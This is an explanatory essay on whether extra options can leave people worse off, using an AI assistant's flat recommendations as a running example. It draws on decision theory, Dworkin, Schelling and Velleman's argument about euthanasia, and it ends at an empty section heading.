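# When more options make people worse off, and what that means for AI assistants that expand choice

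## The argument that an extra option can never hurt

Economists, philosophers and psychologists have asked whether giving people more options can leave them worse off. The usual presumption is that it cannot, since anyone can ignore an option they dislike. The question matters in practice now that people ask AI assistants to search and recommend on their behalf. For example, an assistant helping someone rent a flat could suggest three flats, or thirty that include the same three. The question is then whether the longer list could leave the renter worse off.

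An option set is the collection of alternatives from which a person chooses exactly one. Economists also call it a menu or an opportunity set. The argument that more is never worse is about the size of this set, which differs from the number of decisions a person makes. The philosopher Michael Cholbi (2016) points out that the title of his paper, *Is it always better to have more choices?*, can refer to either. An assistant that asks the renter to approve every message to every landlord increases the number of decisions without adding any flats to choose from.

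### From the best member to the whole set

Suppose the renter, knowing everything relevant, would put a flat by the canal at 8, a flat near the station at 6 and a garden flat out of town at 5. They can live in only one of them, so it seems natural to say that the list as a whole is worth 8. Economists call this figure the indirect utility of the option set: the value of the set, taken to be the value of its best member. Writing u(a) for the value of option a,

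V(A) = the largest u(a) among all a in A.

Now the assistant adds a fourth flat. If it is worth 7, the renter still takes the canal flat and V stays at 8. If it is worth 9, the renter takes the new flat and V rises to 9. V does not fall in either case. *Preference for Commitment*, a set of lecture slides by the economist Mark Dean (2022), gives the same two-case proof. The argument extends to additions of any size, because if B contains everything in A, the best member of A is still in B, so V(B) is at least V(A). Thirty flats that include the original three are therefore worth at least as much as the three.

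The general condition, called monotonicity, is that adding an option never lowers the ranking of an option set. The addition may leave the ranking unchanged, and under indirect utility most additions do.

Indirect utility is a stronger idea than monotonicity. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps 1979) gives a test for it, which the survey *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik 2001) restates. A complete and consistent ranking of option sets comes from indirect utility exactly when merging a set with another that ranks no higher leaves it as good as before. A renter who thinks a second agency's list is no better than the first should then see no gain in having both, but many renters would still want both.

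The same reasoning applies to removing options. In *Freedom of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1987) observed that in standard theory, a consumer who lost every affordable bundle of goods except the best one would count as exactly as well off. By that standard, the renter loses nothing if the assistant deletes every flat but the one by the canal. So the argument gives no reason to offer thirty suggestions instead of one when the assistant already knows which flat is best. The longer list has to be justified by the assistant not knowing which flat is best, or by some value in choosing that indirect utility doesn't measure.

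### Four assumptions

The proof is valid, so anyone who thinks extra options can do harm has to reject something that goes into it. Four assumptions matter.

The argument assumes that choosing takes no time or effort. *Ranking opportunity sets, indirect utility and indifferences* (Potoms and Lauwers, 2012) states this assumption in explaining monotonicity: a larger set does not hurt the chooser by making selection more complex. That does not hold in general for a chooser with limited time or computing power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Harmful Options*, notes that one could write an invincible chess program in a single line if its only legal move were the winning one. Suppose the best of thirty flats is worth 9 to a renter and the best on a shortlist of three is worth 8, but reading all thirty listings takes extra effort equivalent to a loss of 2. The renter ends up with 7 from the full list instead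 of 8 from the shortlist. If the best of the thirty were worth 11, the full list would leave them with 9 and be the better choice. Without the assumption, more options can hurt, but only when the extra effort outweighs the gain from a better choice.

The proof also assumes that nobody else reacts to the new option. Suppose one of the added flats is next door to the renter's mother. Before it became available, the renter didn't have to explain living across town. The renter can still take the canal flat, but if the mother knows about the flat next door, she will know that the renter turned it down. Reactions can also help the renter. A landlord who learns that the renter has twenty-nine alternatives may lower the rent. The proof leaves out both effects because it fixes u(a) before anyone else hears of the list.

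The argument also assumes that the chooser will pick the best option, which Dean states openly as the standard way to assess a menu. If a coin toss decides instead, an extra option can hurt. A toss between the canal flat at 8 and the garden flat at 5 is worth 6.5 on average, which is less than the canal flat alone. Barberà and colleagues open their survey with a case of this form, where adding a worse alternative makes a set worse for anyone who goes by expected value. Real choosers fall somewhere between a coin toss and perfect judgment. A renter may prefer a damp flat to the canal flat because of its flattering photographs, and discover only in January that it is worse. A roof terrace can also tempt a renter who knows the rent is too high.

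Finally, the argument requires that an option's value not depend on what else is on offer. Yudkowsky imagines a luxury car that would look splendid beside an ordinary saloon but looks slow beside a Ferrari and thirsty beside a Prius. The canal flat could suffer in the same way on a list where one flat has a bigger kitchen, another has more light and a third is cheaper. If the renter then enjoys living there less, the flat's value must be written as u(a, B) rather than u(a), because it depends on the set B of available flats. The best value in a larger set can then fall below the best value in a smaller one, even though the larger set still contains every flat from the smaller one.

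### Pure additions and replacements

A defender of the argument can answer these objections by describing the options more fully. "The canal flat after ten minutes' reading" and "the canal flat after a lost evening" are different options. If the second is worth less, monotonicity still holds, because the long list never contained the first. The same method handles the examples of the renter's mother and the bigger kitchen. The theorem remains true, but on these fuller descriptions the thirty-flat list no longer contains everything on the three-flat list, so the theorem can't show which list is better.

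The theorem covers pure additions, which are changes that add an option and alter nothing else about the situation. Many changes that look like pure additions replace one situation with another. The blog post *Making Suicide an Option* (2009) recounts an example from the philosopher David Velleman. A person would most like to stay at home for the evening by default, that is, without making an active choice. Then an invitation to dinner arrives. The person can still stay at home, but only by refusing, which is a different and less attractive thing to do. The invitation adds the option of dinner but removes the option of staying at home without having declined anyone.

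Velleman uses the example in *Against the Right to Die*, a paper on euthanasia. He argues that having a right to die would harm some patients even if they chose wisely whether to use it, because the right would turn staying alive from a default into a choice. He weighs only this consideration and draws no final conclusion about the law. His case is an unusually clear objection to the argument from indirect utility because the harm doesn't depend on the patient making a mistake.

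The same distinction matters in a much larger dispute, over whether blood should be bought and sold. In the early 1970s the economist Kenneth Arrow defended economists' usual assumption that a new market gives people more choice and so increases benefits. If hospitals begin to pay some donors, everyone else can still give for nothing. Peter Singer's *Altruism and Commerce* (1973) accepted that people keep the right to give but denied that giving stays the same. When nobody can buy blood, a donor supplies something that a sick stranger can get only through other people's goodwill, but once blood is sold, the donation saves somebody the price of buying it. Singer drew on figures from Richard Titmuss's book *The Gift Relationship*. Between 1961 and 1967 donations in England and Wales, all of them unpaid, rose by 31 percent. In New York, where donors could be paid or unpaid, voluntary community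 donations fell from 20 percent of the total in 1956 to 1 percent in 1966. Singer granted that controlled experiments were impossible here, and the trend could also have arisen because blood banks turned to payment when gifts were already falling short. Still, Arrow's argument requires the market to add an option without changing the existing one, and these figures are at least a reason to doubt that it did.

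The philosopher John Rawls used a similar idea to argue that people choosing principles for their society would want the most extensive liberty compatible with the same liberty for others. They would not mind having too much, since nobody has to use it. Gerald Dworkin's essay "Is More Choice Better Than Less?" is the best-known philosophical challenge to the argument that an extra option can never hurt. His reply to Rawls, as Michael Green (2012) reports it in *Dworkin on choice*, is that everybody gets the liberty, so a person can object to it without ever using their own share. If I am free to play the drums at midnight, so is my neighbour, and I may have to listen even if I never play.

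### Freedom, welfare and capability

People disagree partly because some are asking whether an added option increases freedom, while others are asking whether it increases welfare. Someone who concludes that it increases freedom can easily assume that it also increases welfare.

Monotonicity looks very safe as a claim about freedom. Clemens Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, call it uncontroversial that expanding someone's opportunities never reduces their freedom to choose. Economists disagree about whether every added option increases freedom, with those who rank option sets by counting their members on one side and those who also consider preferences on the other. But whichever side is right, nothing follows about welfare. Sen insists on distinguishing the extent of a person's freedom from its importance to their well-being. He also criticises a common inference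 among economists in the opposite direction, that if a person would have chosen the same thing anyway, her freedom did not change. Barberà and colleagues likewise allow that one option set can offer more freedom than another while the extra freedom has no value for the person who has it.

A third concept is what Sen calls capability. He defines a functioning as something a person is or does, such as being well fed or taking part in public life, and a person's capability as the combinations of functionings they are really able to achieve. In his example, two people own identical bicycles, but one has a disability that prevents cycling, so only the other gains a way of getting about. People differ a great deal in what they can achieve with the same goods and formal permissions.

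The three answers can easily differ for a single flat. Suppose the thirty-first suggestion is sound but ordinary. It adds to the renter's freedom if freedom is a simple count of options. It slightly lowers their welfare, because it takes five minutes to read and reject. It leaves their capability unchanged if it allows no way of living that the other thirty didn't already allow. Now suppose the renter uses a wheelchair, and this is the first flat on the list without stairs. The thirty earlier flats added almost nothing to their capability, but this one adds a good deal, even if they end up deciding to stay with a sister.

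### Why people value choice at all

Indirect utility values a set of options only by its best member. People plainly care about more than that, and some of their reasons are ordinary.

An assistant that serves thousands of renters cannot send them all the canal flat, because their tastes differ. Even a single renter may not know what they will want next month. Suppose there is an even chance that their office will move across town. The canal flat is worth 8 to them if the office stays and 3 if it moves, and the station flat is worth 6 if the office stays and 7 if it moves. Committing now to the canal flat is worth 5.5 on average, and committing to the station flat is worth 6.5. Keeping both open until the renter knows about the move is worth 7.5, because they can then take the canal flat if the office stays and the station flat if it moves. This is the "preference for flexibility" that Kreps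 set out to model, in which two sets together can be strictly better than either alone. It fails the merging test for indirect utility but still satisfies monotonicity.

Other reasons for wanting more options have less to do with getting the best flat. Viewing several places teaches renters what they care about, which they may not have known when they wrote to the assistant. Choosing a houseboat over a tower block can express who they are. A renter offered only one flat cannot reject it in favour of another, so they have little opportunity to exercise their agency. Barberà and colleagues trace the idea that choosing develops a person's faculties back to John Stuart Mill, and they quote Robert Nozick's view that shaping a life by one's own plan gives it meaning. Johan Gustafsson, in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, describes it as a standard liberal claim that freedom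 of choice is valuable for its own sake as well as for what it brings. People who accept all these reasons can still disagree about how much choice is enough.

Not every reason for valuing choice favours a longer list. The economist Robert Sugden, whose argument Barberà and colleagues report, pointed out that choosing among three options may take a lot of thought when none is obviously best, and that adding a fourth that is plainly better can make that thought unnecessary. If choice matters because it exercises judgement, a renter who is struggling to choose between three flats loses some of that value when a perfect fourth is offered, even though she ends up with a better home.

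## The effort and responsibility of choosing

Gerald Dworkin's *Is more choice better than less?* (1988), an essay first published in 1982, has two opposing epigraphs. Dostoyevsky writes that people want independent choice, whatever the consequences, and Kierkegaard writes that someone for whom everything is possible can go astray in every possible way. Dworkin then turns to economists, who had by that time applied their methods to voting, tort law, criminal justice, health and education. If they also carried over the assumption that an extra option can't hurt, any reform that added options would look harmless at worst.

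He argues against that assumption, but only by describing cases in which more choice is not desirable. One good case is enough to refute a claim about all of them, so he did not need to show that such cases are common. Critics have since replied that examples of one person being worse off for a while leave open whether more choice is better for a society over time.

Dworkin treated choice mainly as a means to getting what one wants, though he allowed that choosing can also be a pleasure. He thought being recognised as a person capable of making choices was valuable for its own sake, but a thirty-first flat adds nothing to that recognition. This counts against the view, which his cases leave open, that choice is good in itself and every added option therefore brings some benefit, even when other things outweigh it. Keith Dowding's *Choice* (1992) takes a similar position, arguing that increasing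 choice has little value in itself, except that deciding helps people discover what they prefer. Even philosophers who think a good life needs options can reject the rule that more is better. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, points out that people also lead their lives on their own terms by giving options up, as they do when they marry.

Bhattacharya (2020), in *When and why might choice in public services have intrinsic (dis)value?*, separates the value of choosing from the value of the outcome by imagining two worlds. In one, every family chooses a school. In the other, an all-knowing planner assigns each family the school it would have chosen, without asking. The children attend the same schools in both worlds, so if families in the second are better off in any respect, it must be because they did not choose. They avoid the first two of Dworkin's costs, the effort of choosing and responsibility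 for the choice.

### What it costs to find the best option

Bhattacharya divides the effort of choosing into stages. People first have to find out about the options through research, visits or advice. Then they have to absorb what they found and think about it, and if they are choosing with someone else, they may also have to negotiate. All of this takes time they could have spent on something else, and some of it is unpleasant in itself. For example, a patient choosing between a nearby medical practice, a familiar one and a highly rated one has to face the fact that no practice is all three.

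A longer list makes the chooser worse off when the extra effort outweighs the gain from a better choice, even if the chooser makes no mistake. A small model shows when this happens.

Suppose each flat is worth something between 0 and 1 to the renter, with every value in that range equally likely. The renter can't tell a flat's value without viewing it, no landlord will sign without a viewing, and each viewing costs 0.02 on the same scale. With n flats on the list, the best is worth n/(n+1) on average. (Scatter n points at random on a line from 0 to 1 and they leave n+1 gaps, counting the two ends, all with the same average length. The highest point falls one gap short of 1.) So a renter who views every flat can expect

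n/(n+1) − 0.02n.

One flat gives 0.48. Six flats give about 0.74, which is the most this renter can get. Twenty-four flats give 0.48 again, and forty-nine give zero because the viewings cancel out the expected value of the best flat. The figure falls after six because each extra flat adds less than the one before, while each viewing subtracts the same amount. The sixth flat raises the expected value of the best by 1/42, or about 0.024, which is slightly more than a viewing subtracts, but the seventh raises it by only 1/56, or about 0.018, which is slightly less.

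The best length for the list depends heavily on the effort of looking. If the effort of each viewing were set at 0.005 instead of 0.02, the best length would be thirteen. These values are relative to what is at stake, so an afternoon of viewings counts for much more when someone is taking a flat for a month than when they are signing a ten-year lease.

### Stopping early

In the model, twenty-four options can be much worse than six because the renter must view every flat. But a renter offered twenty-four could pick six at random, view those and ignore the rest. The expected result would then be 0.74, the same as with only six on offer.

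An even better method is to stop as soon as a flat is good enough. Suppose the best flat so far is worth r. The next flat has a probability of 1 − r of being better, and if it is better, the average improvement is (1 − r)/2. Another viewing is therefore worth (1 − r)²/2, which is more than 0.02 only while r is below 0.8. So the renter should take the first flat worth at least 0.8, or the best one seen if the list runs out.

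| Flats on the list | Expected net value if the renter views all of them | Expected net value if the renter stops at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| 12 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 24 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| 49 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

A longer list never hurts a renter who stops at the first flat that will do, so monotonicity holds again. The figures in the last column keep rising towards 0.8 (the last three differ only beyond the second decimal place), and on a long list the renter views about five flats on average before finding an acceptable one.

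This is a serious reply to the argument from the effort of choosing. Choosing still takes effort, since even the renter who stops has gone to five viewings. But the reply shows that extra options can't make someone worse off on their own. Something also has to keep the person from stopping or ignoring the extra options.

### When ignoring is hard

Sometimes extra options make the others harder to find. The list of six flats is worth 0.77 to a renter who stops sensibly. If eighteen flats that are already let are added to the list, and the renter can discover this only by visiting them, each real flat takes roughly four trips to find, which lowers the renter's result by about 0.08. It then becomes sensible to settle for a flat worth about 0.6, and the renter's expected result falls to about the same level. The six original flats are still there, and the renter is free to ignore the other eighteen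 but doesn't know which they are. Strictly, this is not a pure addition, because the new listings make the old ones harder to reach. Labelling the eighteen "already let" would undo nearly all of the harm without removing any listings.

The stopping rule also relies on knowledge that people often lack. The renter in the model knows that flats range from 0 to 1 and that 0.8 is a good one. Someone new to the city may not know whether a flat worth 0.8 is a bargain or whether the next street is full of better ones, so they have to view some flats just to learn when to stop.

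In other cases people could easily stop looking but aren't allowed to. A hiring panel that has promised to read every application can't appoint the first good candidate and leave the rest unread. Each extra application takes time to read, whether or not it leads to a better appointment.

Some options are also hard to ignore once a person knows about them. A shopper can easily walk past twenty kinds of jam, but a parent who hears of an experimental operation for a sick child can hardly avoid thinking about it, even if they decide against it. The responsibility Dworkin describes adds to the effort of deciding. The parent keeps reading late into the night partly because, if things go badly, someone may ask why the child didn't have the operation.

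### Being answerable for the outcome

Suppose the renter's flat turns out to be damp and their daughter develops a cough. If the council had assigned the flat, friends would sympathise and the renter would write the council an angry letter. If the renter had picked it from a list of thirty, friends might ask whether they had checked the walls. The damp is equally bad in both cases, but in the second the renter is partly responsible for having chosen the flat.

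Dworkin describes responsibility as a cost because once a person could have chosen otherwise, others can hold the outcome against them, and they can hold it against themselves. Bhattacharya says this pressure begins before the decision, because a person who knows that nobody else can be blamed may come to dread making a mistake.

Velleman builds on Dworkin to explain why responsibility for a choice matters even to people who choose well. If others think you chose your situation, they will hold you responsible for it and can ask you to justify it. Velleman thinks you aren't just being insecure if you care about having an answer, because giving reasons that others accept helps you remain someone they will talk to and cooperate with. But you may have excellent reasons that are hard to explain or that others don't want to hear. Velleman adds that the trouble often comes from being seen to have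 an option, so you can be asked to justify turning down something that was never really open to you.

A new option can expose a person to blame whether or not she takes it. Stith (2011), in *Anti-Choice*, uses the example of a legal kidney market. Someone who sells a kidney and later falls ill gets less sympathy than someone who lost one to cancer, because she chose to give hers up. But someone who keeps both kidneys and stays poor may also get less sympathy, since relatives can tell her that she had a way to raise the money. While the sale was illegal, nobody could blame her for either outcome. Stith also argues against legal abortion and assisted suicide, but this point doesn't depend on those conclusions.

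Stith's second example shows that the cost can also be financial. A careful driver runs over the foot of a footballer who has dashed into the road after a ball. A cheap operation would almost certainly mend the foot, but the footballer refuses it and is left permanently disabled. The driver will feel less responsible for the disability than for the original break. The law is similar, Stith notes, because someone who wrongfully injures another person does not ordinarily have to pay for harm the victim could have avoided. If no such operation existed, the disability would count as part of the original injury.

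Footballers are still better off with surgeons. Most people would take the operation and walk again, and a working foot matters far more to them than a lost claim against the driver. The option harms only someone who would refuse it. The burden of responsibility is real, but it has to be weighed against the option's value, and the value will usually be greater when the option is valuable and most people want it. The burden matters most when few people want the option and everyone else can see that it is available.

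New options can also shift responsibility from one group to another. In a Pomona College class on Dworkin's essay, an economist suggested that birth control and legal abortion had made women responsible for whether a child was born outside marriage, and that men then felt less pressure to marry, which left women worse off. If so, the change could have harmed even women who never used either option. The class notes leave open whether women's welfare declined, and the suggestion doesn't account for how much women gained from being able to decide.

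Responsibility for a choice is a burden, but it comes with something people value. Bhattacharya reports the philosopher Claudia Mills's view that people want the central facts of their lives, such as their work and whether they have children, to be partly their own choice. They can't have that without some responsibility for how those things turn out. Few people would feel that their life story had lost anything if someone else picked their washing powder, so small choices offer less to make up for the effort and responsibility of choosing.

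### Handing the choice to someone else

If the effort and responsibility of choosing are the problem, people can let someone else choose, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls "choosing not to choose." Someone who can either decide or leave the decision to an expert has one more option than someone who must decide, so adding an option seems to solve the problem.

Delegating a choice often saves effort. *Decisions about Decisions* (2023) sorts the ways of avoiding a hard decision by when the effort falls and on whom. Some take a lot of work in advance and little afterwards, as when a renter settles on firm rules and then applies them without thinking. Others, like tossing a coin, take little effort throughout. Others take little effort at first but pass the work of the final decision to another person. Passing on the work doesn't necessarily reduce the total. If the renter asks a busy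 brother to do the viewings, and each one takes effort worth 0.02 from him as well, the family has saved nothing. But a letting agent who can check a flat with effort worth 0.005 can hold out for one worth 0.9. On a long list, the expected result after subtracting the agent's effort would be about 0.90, which is better than the renter could do alone on a list of any length.

Responsibility is harder to get rid of. Walker (2022), in *Value of choice*, describes a patient who talks over his treatment with his adult daughter, says he doesn't know what to do, and asks her to decide. She chooses to forgo active treatment. Walker uses the case to argue that doctors may act on a choice made this way, but the responsibility has passed to the daughter. If her father dies, she will have to explain the decision to the rest of the family and live with it. She may not have been free to refuse, either.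 Velleman observes that leaving someone the option of doing us a favour can oblige them to do it, and a daughter whose sick father asks for help is in that position.

The father also keeps some responsibility, since he chose to ask her and could have asked someone else. How much the person who delegates keeps seems to depend on the kind of decision. Bhattacharya lists conditions under which it isn't disrespectful for an expert to decide on someone's behalf: the expert really does know better, the person accepts this, and the decision is about the means to an end rather than the end itself. A mechanic who replaces a faulty brake light without asking meets all of them. A doctor who gives a blood transfusion to a patient whose religion forbids it does not, because the doctor has ranked the patient's health above their faith. These conditions are about respect, but they are also a fair guide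 to blame. People don't blame a driver for letting the garage pick the bulb, but they will probably blame parents who let an agency pick their child's school if the child is unhappy there, and having left the choice to the agency won't excuse the parents much.

So delegation can remove most of the responsibility for technical decisions, which is the responsibility people tend to mind least. When people delegate decisions about how to live, they pass some of the responsibility to another person and keep the rest.

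The only way to completely spare someone the responsibility of choosing may be not to offer the option. Asking first whether they want it doesn't help much. Velleman points out that if an invitation would put you in an awkward position, being asked whether you'd like to be invited usually will too. He concludes that people must sometimes withhold an option without asking.

Walker's argument explains why that is risky. A patient may value the opportunity to choose even if he doesn't intend to use it, because a doctor who denies him a choice that others would get shows that she thinks he is less competent, or less important, than they are. He still gets the recognition that comes with being offered the choice if he hands the decision back to his doctor, but not if he never hears about it. Walker allows that a doctor can leave out a treatment that wouldn't work without implying anything about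 the patient. But a doctor who leaves out a treatment that might work, to spare the patient the burden of deciding, has judged that the burden would be worse for him than losing the chance of treatment, and he might disagree.

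## Options that do harm through other people

An option can make someone worse off even if deciding about it takes no effort and nobody would blame them for the result. If robbers know that a night cashier in a convenience store can open the safe, they have a reason to come in with a gun. It would then be sensible for her to open it, but she would be better off without the option. It can harm her even if she never uses it, because she has still had a gun pointed at her if the police arrest the robber before she opens the safe.

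Velleman credits this kind of case to Dworkin, who was extending the work of Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and threats. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives other examples. Some trucks carried signs saying that the driver had no control over the alarm and locks, and banks fitted their vaults with time locks. At Yale, where Schelling taught, instructors could not change a grade once they had recorded it, so students had nothing to gain by pestering them. The secret ballot protects voters in the same way, since someone who can't prove how she voted has nothing to sell. Secrecy has to be compulsory, because if voters could choose to show their ballots, an employer could ask to see them.

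### A game in which giving in is an option

A simple game shows how the harm happens. You are in a dispute with a rival, who moves first and either yields or makes a demand. If the rival makes a demand, you respond.

| What happens | You get | The rival gets |
|---|---|---|
| The rival yields | 3 | 1 |
| The rival makes a demand and you hold firm | 0 | 0 |
| The rival makes a demand and you back down | 1 | 3 |

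Suppose you can only hold firm. The rival gets 0 by making a demand and 1 by yielding, so the rival yields and you get 3. Now suppose you can also back down. If the rival makes a demand, you will back down, because that gets you 1 and holding firm gets you 0. The rival can work this out, and so makes the demand to get 3 instead of 1. The extra option leaves you with 1 instead of 3, even though backing down was the right response to the demand.

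The rival would not have made the demand if you had lacked the option. Indirect utility therefore gives the wrong answer if it is calculated only after the demand has arrived. At that point, holding firm is worth 0 and having the choice is worth 1, so the option looks like a gain.

The harm depends on what the rival believes. If the rival wrongly thinks you can't back down, the rival yields and you get 3. If you can't back down but the rival thinks you can, the rival makes the demand and you both get 0, the worst result. That is why the trucks needed signs. Schelling calls giving up an option in a negotiation "a needless surrender of flexibility" unless the other side can see and understand it.

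It also depends on whether the rival can be deterred. Suppose there is a probability p that the rival will make the demand whether or not you can back down. Without the option to back down you get 3(1 − p) on average, and with it you always get 1, so you are better off without it only if p is below two-thirds. Schelling suggested that a law immediately confining a kidnap victim's friends and relatives would discourage kidnapping by making ransoms hard to collect, though he allowed that it might be impractical. That might protect people in general, but the family of someone already kidnapped would want to be able to pay.

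People in this position sometimes try to remove the option themselves. In another of Schelling's examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. He makes a binding bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than that. At a price of $17,000 the house would cost him $22,000, so a seller who knows about the bet has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. But the seller can offer the third party a little money to cancel the bet, or may already have made a similar bet about the lowest price to accept. If both are bound by such bets, there is no sale.

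Union officials do something similar when they stir up their members before wage talks. Management can then see that the officials couldn't accept a low offer even if they wanted to. Velleman describes the reverse case, in which the members authorise their leader to accept a pay cut. He may then have to accept one to get a contract, whereas without that authority he might have got a contract with no cut.

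### Pressure to do what others want

Dworkin pointed out that an option can expose you to pressure from relatives, friends and society at large, as well as from opponents in a negotiation. In *Parental Responsibility, Autonomy and Genetic Enhancement*, Annegarn discusses Dworkin's example of choosing a child's sex. Once parents can choose, grandparents who want a boy can ask for one instead of only hoping, and parents who would have been happy with either sex have to give in or refuse.

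Annegarn supports this with figures on births. Without intervention, 103 to 107 boys are born for every 100 girls. The highest ratios occur in countries where people prefer sons, have small families and can easily access sex-selection technology. These figures show that many parents used the technology, but not whether they gave in to relatives or wanted a son themselves.

In some of Dworkin's other examples, the harm comes largely from other people having the option and perhaps using it. If the law lets people work on the Sabbath, a shopkeeper can still close, but can no longer be sure that everyone else is resting too. If the law allows divorce, a couple who would never use it may still find that marriage gives them less assurance. Annegarn adds a similar example, steroids in sport. An athlete can refuse them, but if rivals take them, refusing may mean giving up a goal after years of training.

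We can tell the two kinds of harm apart by considering what happens when only one person has the option. An athlete gains an advantage if no one else may take steroids, but a cashier who can open the safe is still a target for robbers, and parents who can choose their child's sex may still face pressure from the grandparents. Dworkin accepted that a society may have to put up with such pressure when people have a right to the choice, or when having the choice is desirable for other reasons.

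### Velleman's argument step by step

Velleman's dinner invitation shows that an option can do this kind of harm even if nobody applies pressure and the host means only to be kind. Suppose an evening at home with nothing to explain is worth 5 to you, dinner is worth 4, and an evening at home after refusing is worth 3. The invitation lowers the best you can get from 5 to 4. You should accept it, but you can consistently wish you had never been invited.

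Velleman's argument against a right to euthanasia has the same structure, except that the patient loses the chance to stay alive by default rather than to spend a quiet evening at home by default. Existentialists would object that nobody stays alive by default, because we choose every day to go on living. Velleman replies that we don't ordinarily see ourselves or each other that way, and that much of the harm comes from how other people see the patient.

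Once a patient has a formal right to die, other people can ask him to justify staying alive. Velleman thinks the patient will find this hard to do, because our culture has little respect for a life of dependence. The people whose opinion matters most to him are also often the ones who pay for his care or wear themselves out providing it. He may feel that he owes them a justification even if they say nothing, because families rarely discuss such things openly and he has to guess what they think. He could reasonably guess that they have noticed the advantages of his death.

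Someone too ill to do much else may live mainly for the company of other people. If he is given the option of euthanasia, those people may come to think him unreasonable for staying alive, and he may lose their company and with it his reason to live. He could then rightly judge that accepting euthanasia is better than refusing it, although never having the option would have been better than either. Velleman compares this to duelling in a society obsessed with honour. A man who refuses a challenge loses his reputation only because he could have accepted it. If the law can prevent duels, most of the reasons for fighting them disappear. The consent of both men is therefore no defence of duelling, because the option itself gave them a reason to consent.

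He also considers that a patient may feel obliged to die as a favour to an exhausted family. People can usually refuse a favour that would be too much to ask, but a family can't refuse this one in advance if the law guarantees the patient's right to do it.

Velleman thinks some patients are entitled to help in dying, but he objects to a rule that gives the option to every patient who meets certain conditions. He doubts that any rule could separate the patients who would welcome the option from those it would harm. He leans towards letting doctors offer euthanasia without requiring them to, and he is most comfortable with authorities quietly failing to enforce the existing prohibitions. He admits that some patients who need help to die would then not get it, and that the final decision would belong to the doctor.

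### Losing sympathy

Stith argues that a kidney seller gets less sympathy because she chose the operation, and applies the same idea to a grandmother who needs constant care. If she cannot choose to die, her family can see her as struggling against an illness and may even feel privileged to help. If she can, some of them may come to see her suffering as her own choice and help only grudgingly. The effect is worst when she is most ill, because that is when other people can most easily see reasons for her to die and her decision to stay alive seems least reasonable to them.

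She may come to agree with them. Stith quotes a letter to the London *Times* from a woman of ninety who was happy in her nursing home and did not want to die. The woman wrote that if voluntary euthanasia became legal, she would feel it her duty to ask for it, because her 19 descendants needed her legacy. She did not expect anyone to pressure her. Unlike Velleman's patient, who fears losing other people's respect, she seems to have been moved by love for her family and the money they would inherit.

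Restricting the option protects only the people it excludes. If the law allows assisted suicide only for patients with six months to live, nobody can blame a patient with two years left for not choosing it. But the law then marks the lives of eligible patients as worth less than others', and Stith expects families to start thinking about assisted suicide in the seventh month.

### Objections to the argument

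The blog post *Making Suicide an Option* doubts that a change in the law would change how people see staying alive. The assumption that people simply go on living may be so deeply rooted that patients who want euthanasia would ask for it and everyone else would carry on as before. One of Stith's own examples supports this. A struggling mother may legally give up her baby for adoption, yet few people blame her for keeping it. Stith attributes this to people thinking so badly of giving up a child that they don't expect anyone to do it. If that is right, a legal option creates pressure only when others think it reasonable for the person to choose it. People mostly don't think this about adoption, but they might think it about euthanasia for the very patients the law is meant to help.

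The philosopher Dan Brock objected that patients already have a similar option, because they may refuse life-saving treatment, which often amounts to choosing to die. Velleman replies, in a later version of his paper, that this right may harm some patients just as badly, but that society has to tolerate the harm because doctors may not treat people against their will. The reply is consistent, but it also makes his argument testable. If people on dialysis rarely feel that they owe anyone an explanation for continuing treatment, a right to euthanasia would probably do less harm than he fears.

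According to the blog post, Velleman's argument also seems, oddly, to depend on most people rejecting it. If everyone shared his respect for dependent lives, nobody would ask the patient to justify his life. This suggests trying to change people's attitude toward dependence instead of withholding the option, though it doesn't refute Velleman, who is writing about the culture we have.

The belief that a dependent person owes it to the family to die is one attitude that could change. Den Hartogh (2017), in *Relieving one's relatives from the burdens of care*, argues that relatives can never have a claim to the patient's death. If caring for someone becomes more than anyone could reasonably expect of them, their duty to provide that care ends. A patient who accepts this can answer the question of why he is still alive by saying that his family is free to stop. But den Hartogh adds that some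 families will carry on regardless, and that concern for them may then require the patient to refuse their care, even if life without it would be worse than death. So even a patient who doesn't owe it to his relatives to die may still feel the pressure that Velleman describes.

Finally, patients who want the option to die also have a claim. A ban leaves some of them in unbearable pain so that others won't have to explain why they go on living. Velleman concedes that if people had a moral right to end their lives, he would not use the harm to others as an argument against protecting it, but he denies that they have this right, for reasons he gives elsewhere. Someone who believes in the right could therefore accept everything he says about invitations and duels and still support legalisation. Without such a right, the relief of some patients has to be weighed against the burden on others, so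 it matters a good deal how common and how heavy that burden is.

### Finding out whether the burden is real

There is little direct evidence. *'Alive by default'* (Symons and Chua, 2019) concludes that properly evaluating the harms of legal euthanasia will take more research on these burdens. Stith describes arguments of this kind as normative rather than empirical, but cites a 2011 survey by the British disability organisation Scope, in which 70 percent of disabled people were concerned that legalising assisted suicide would put pressure on other disabled people to end their lives early. Because respondents were predicting what would happen to others under a law that didn't exist, the survey shows how widespread the fear was but can't show whether the pressure would follow.

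Evidence on marriages prompted by pregnancy in the United States suggests that expectations can shift, though only partly. Stith cites a study by the economist George Akerlof and colleagues, who found that among white couples, the share of premarital pregnancies that led to marriage began to fall at about the time that unmarried women gained access to contraception and states legalised abortion. They couldn't separate the effects of contraception and abortion. They also reported that students at Berkeley still expected fathers to care for their children, even if they no longer expected them to marry the mothers.

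To test whether the option of euthanasia harms patients, researchers could compare patients with similar illnesses before and after a change in the law, including those who never ask about euthanasia. They could find out whether patients feel they have to justify staying alive and whether their families help them less. This would be more informative than counting the people who choose euthanasia, because Velleman's argument also covers patients who refuse it, and a patient who accepts may be delighted to have the option. Researchers could also compare patients whose doctors raised the subject with patients who raised it themselves. If the harm comes mainly from the offer, it should be greater when the doctor raised the subject, and options that an AI assistant brings up unasked should likewise do more harm than options the user asks about.

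A six-month rule would also let researchers compare patients just inside the limit with patients just outside it. If only those inside feel they have to explain themselves, the option is the likely cause. A small difference would be harder to interpret, because patients just outside the limit would already feel some of the pressure if Stith is right about the seventh month.

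## Temptation, regret and predictable mistakes

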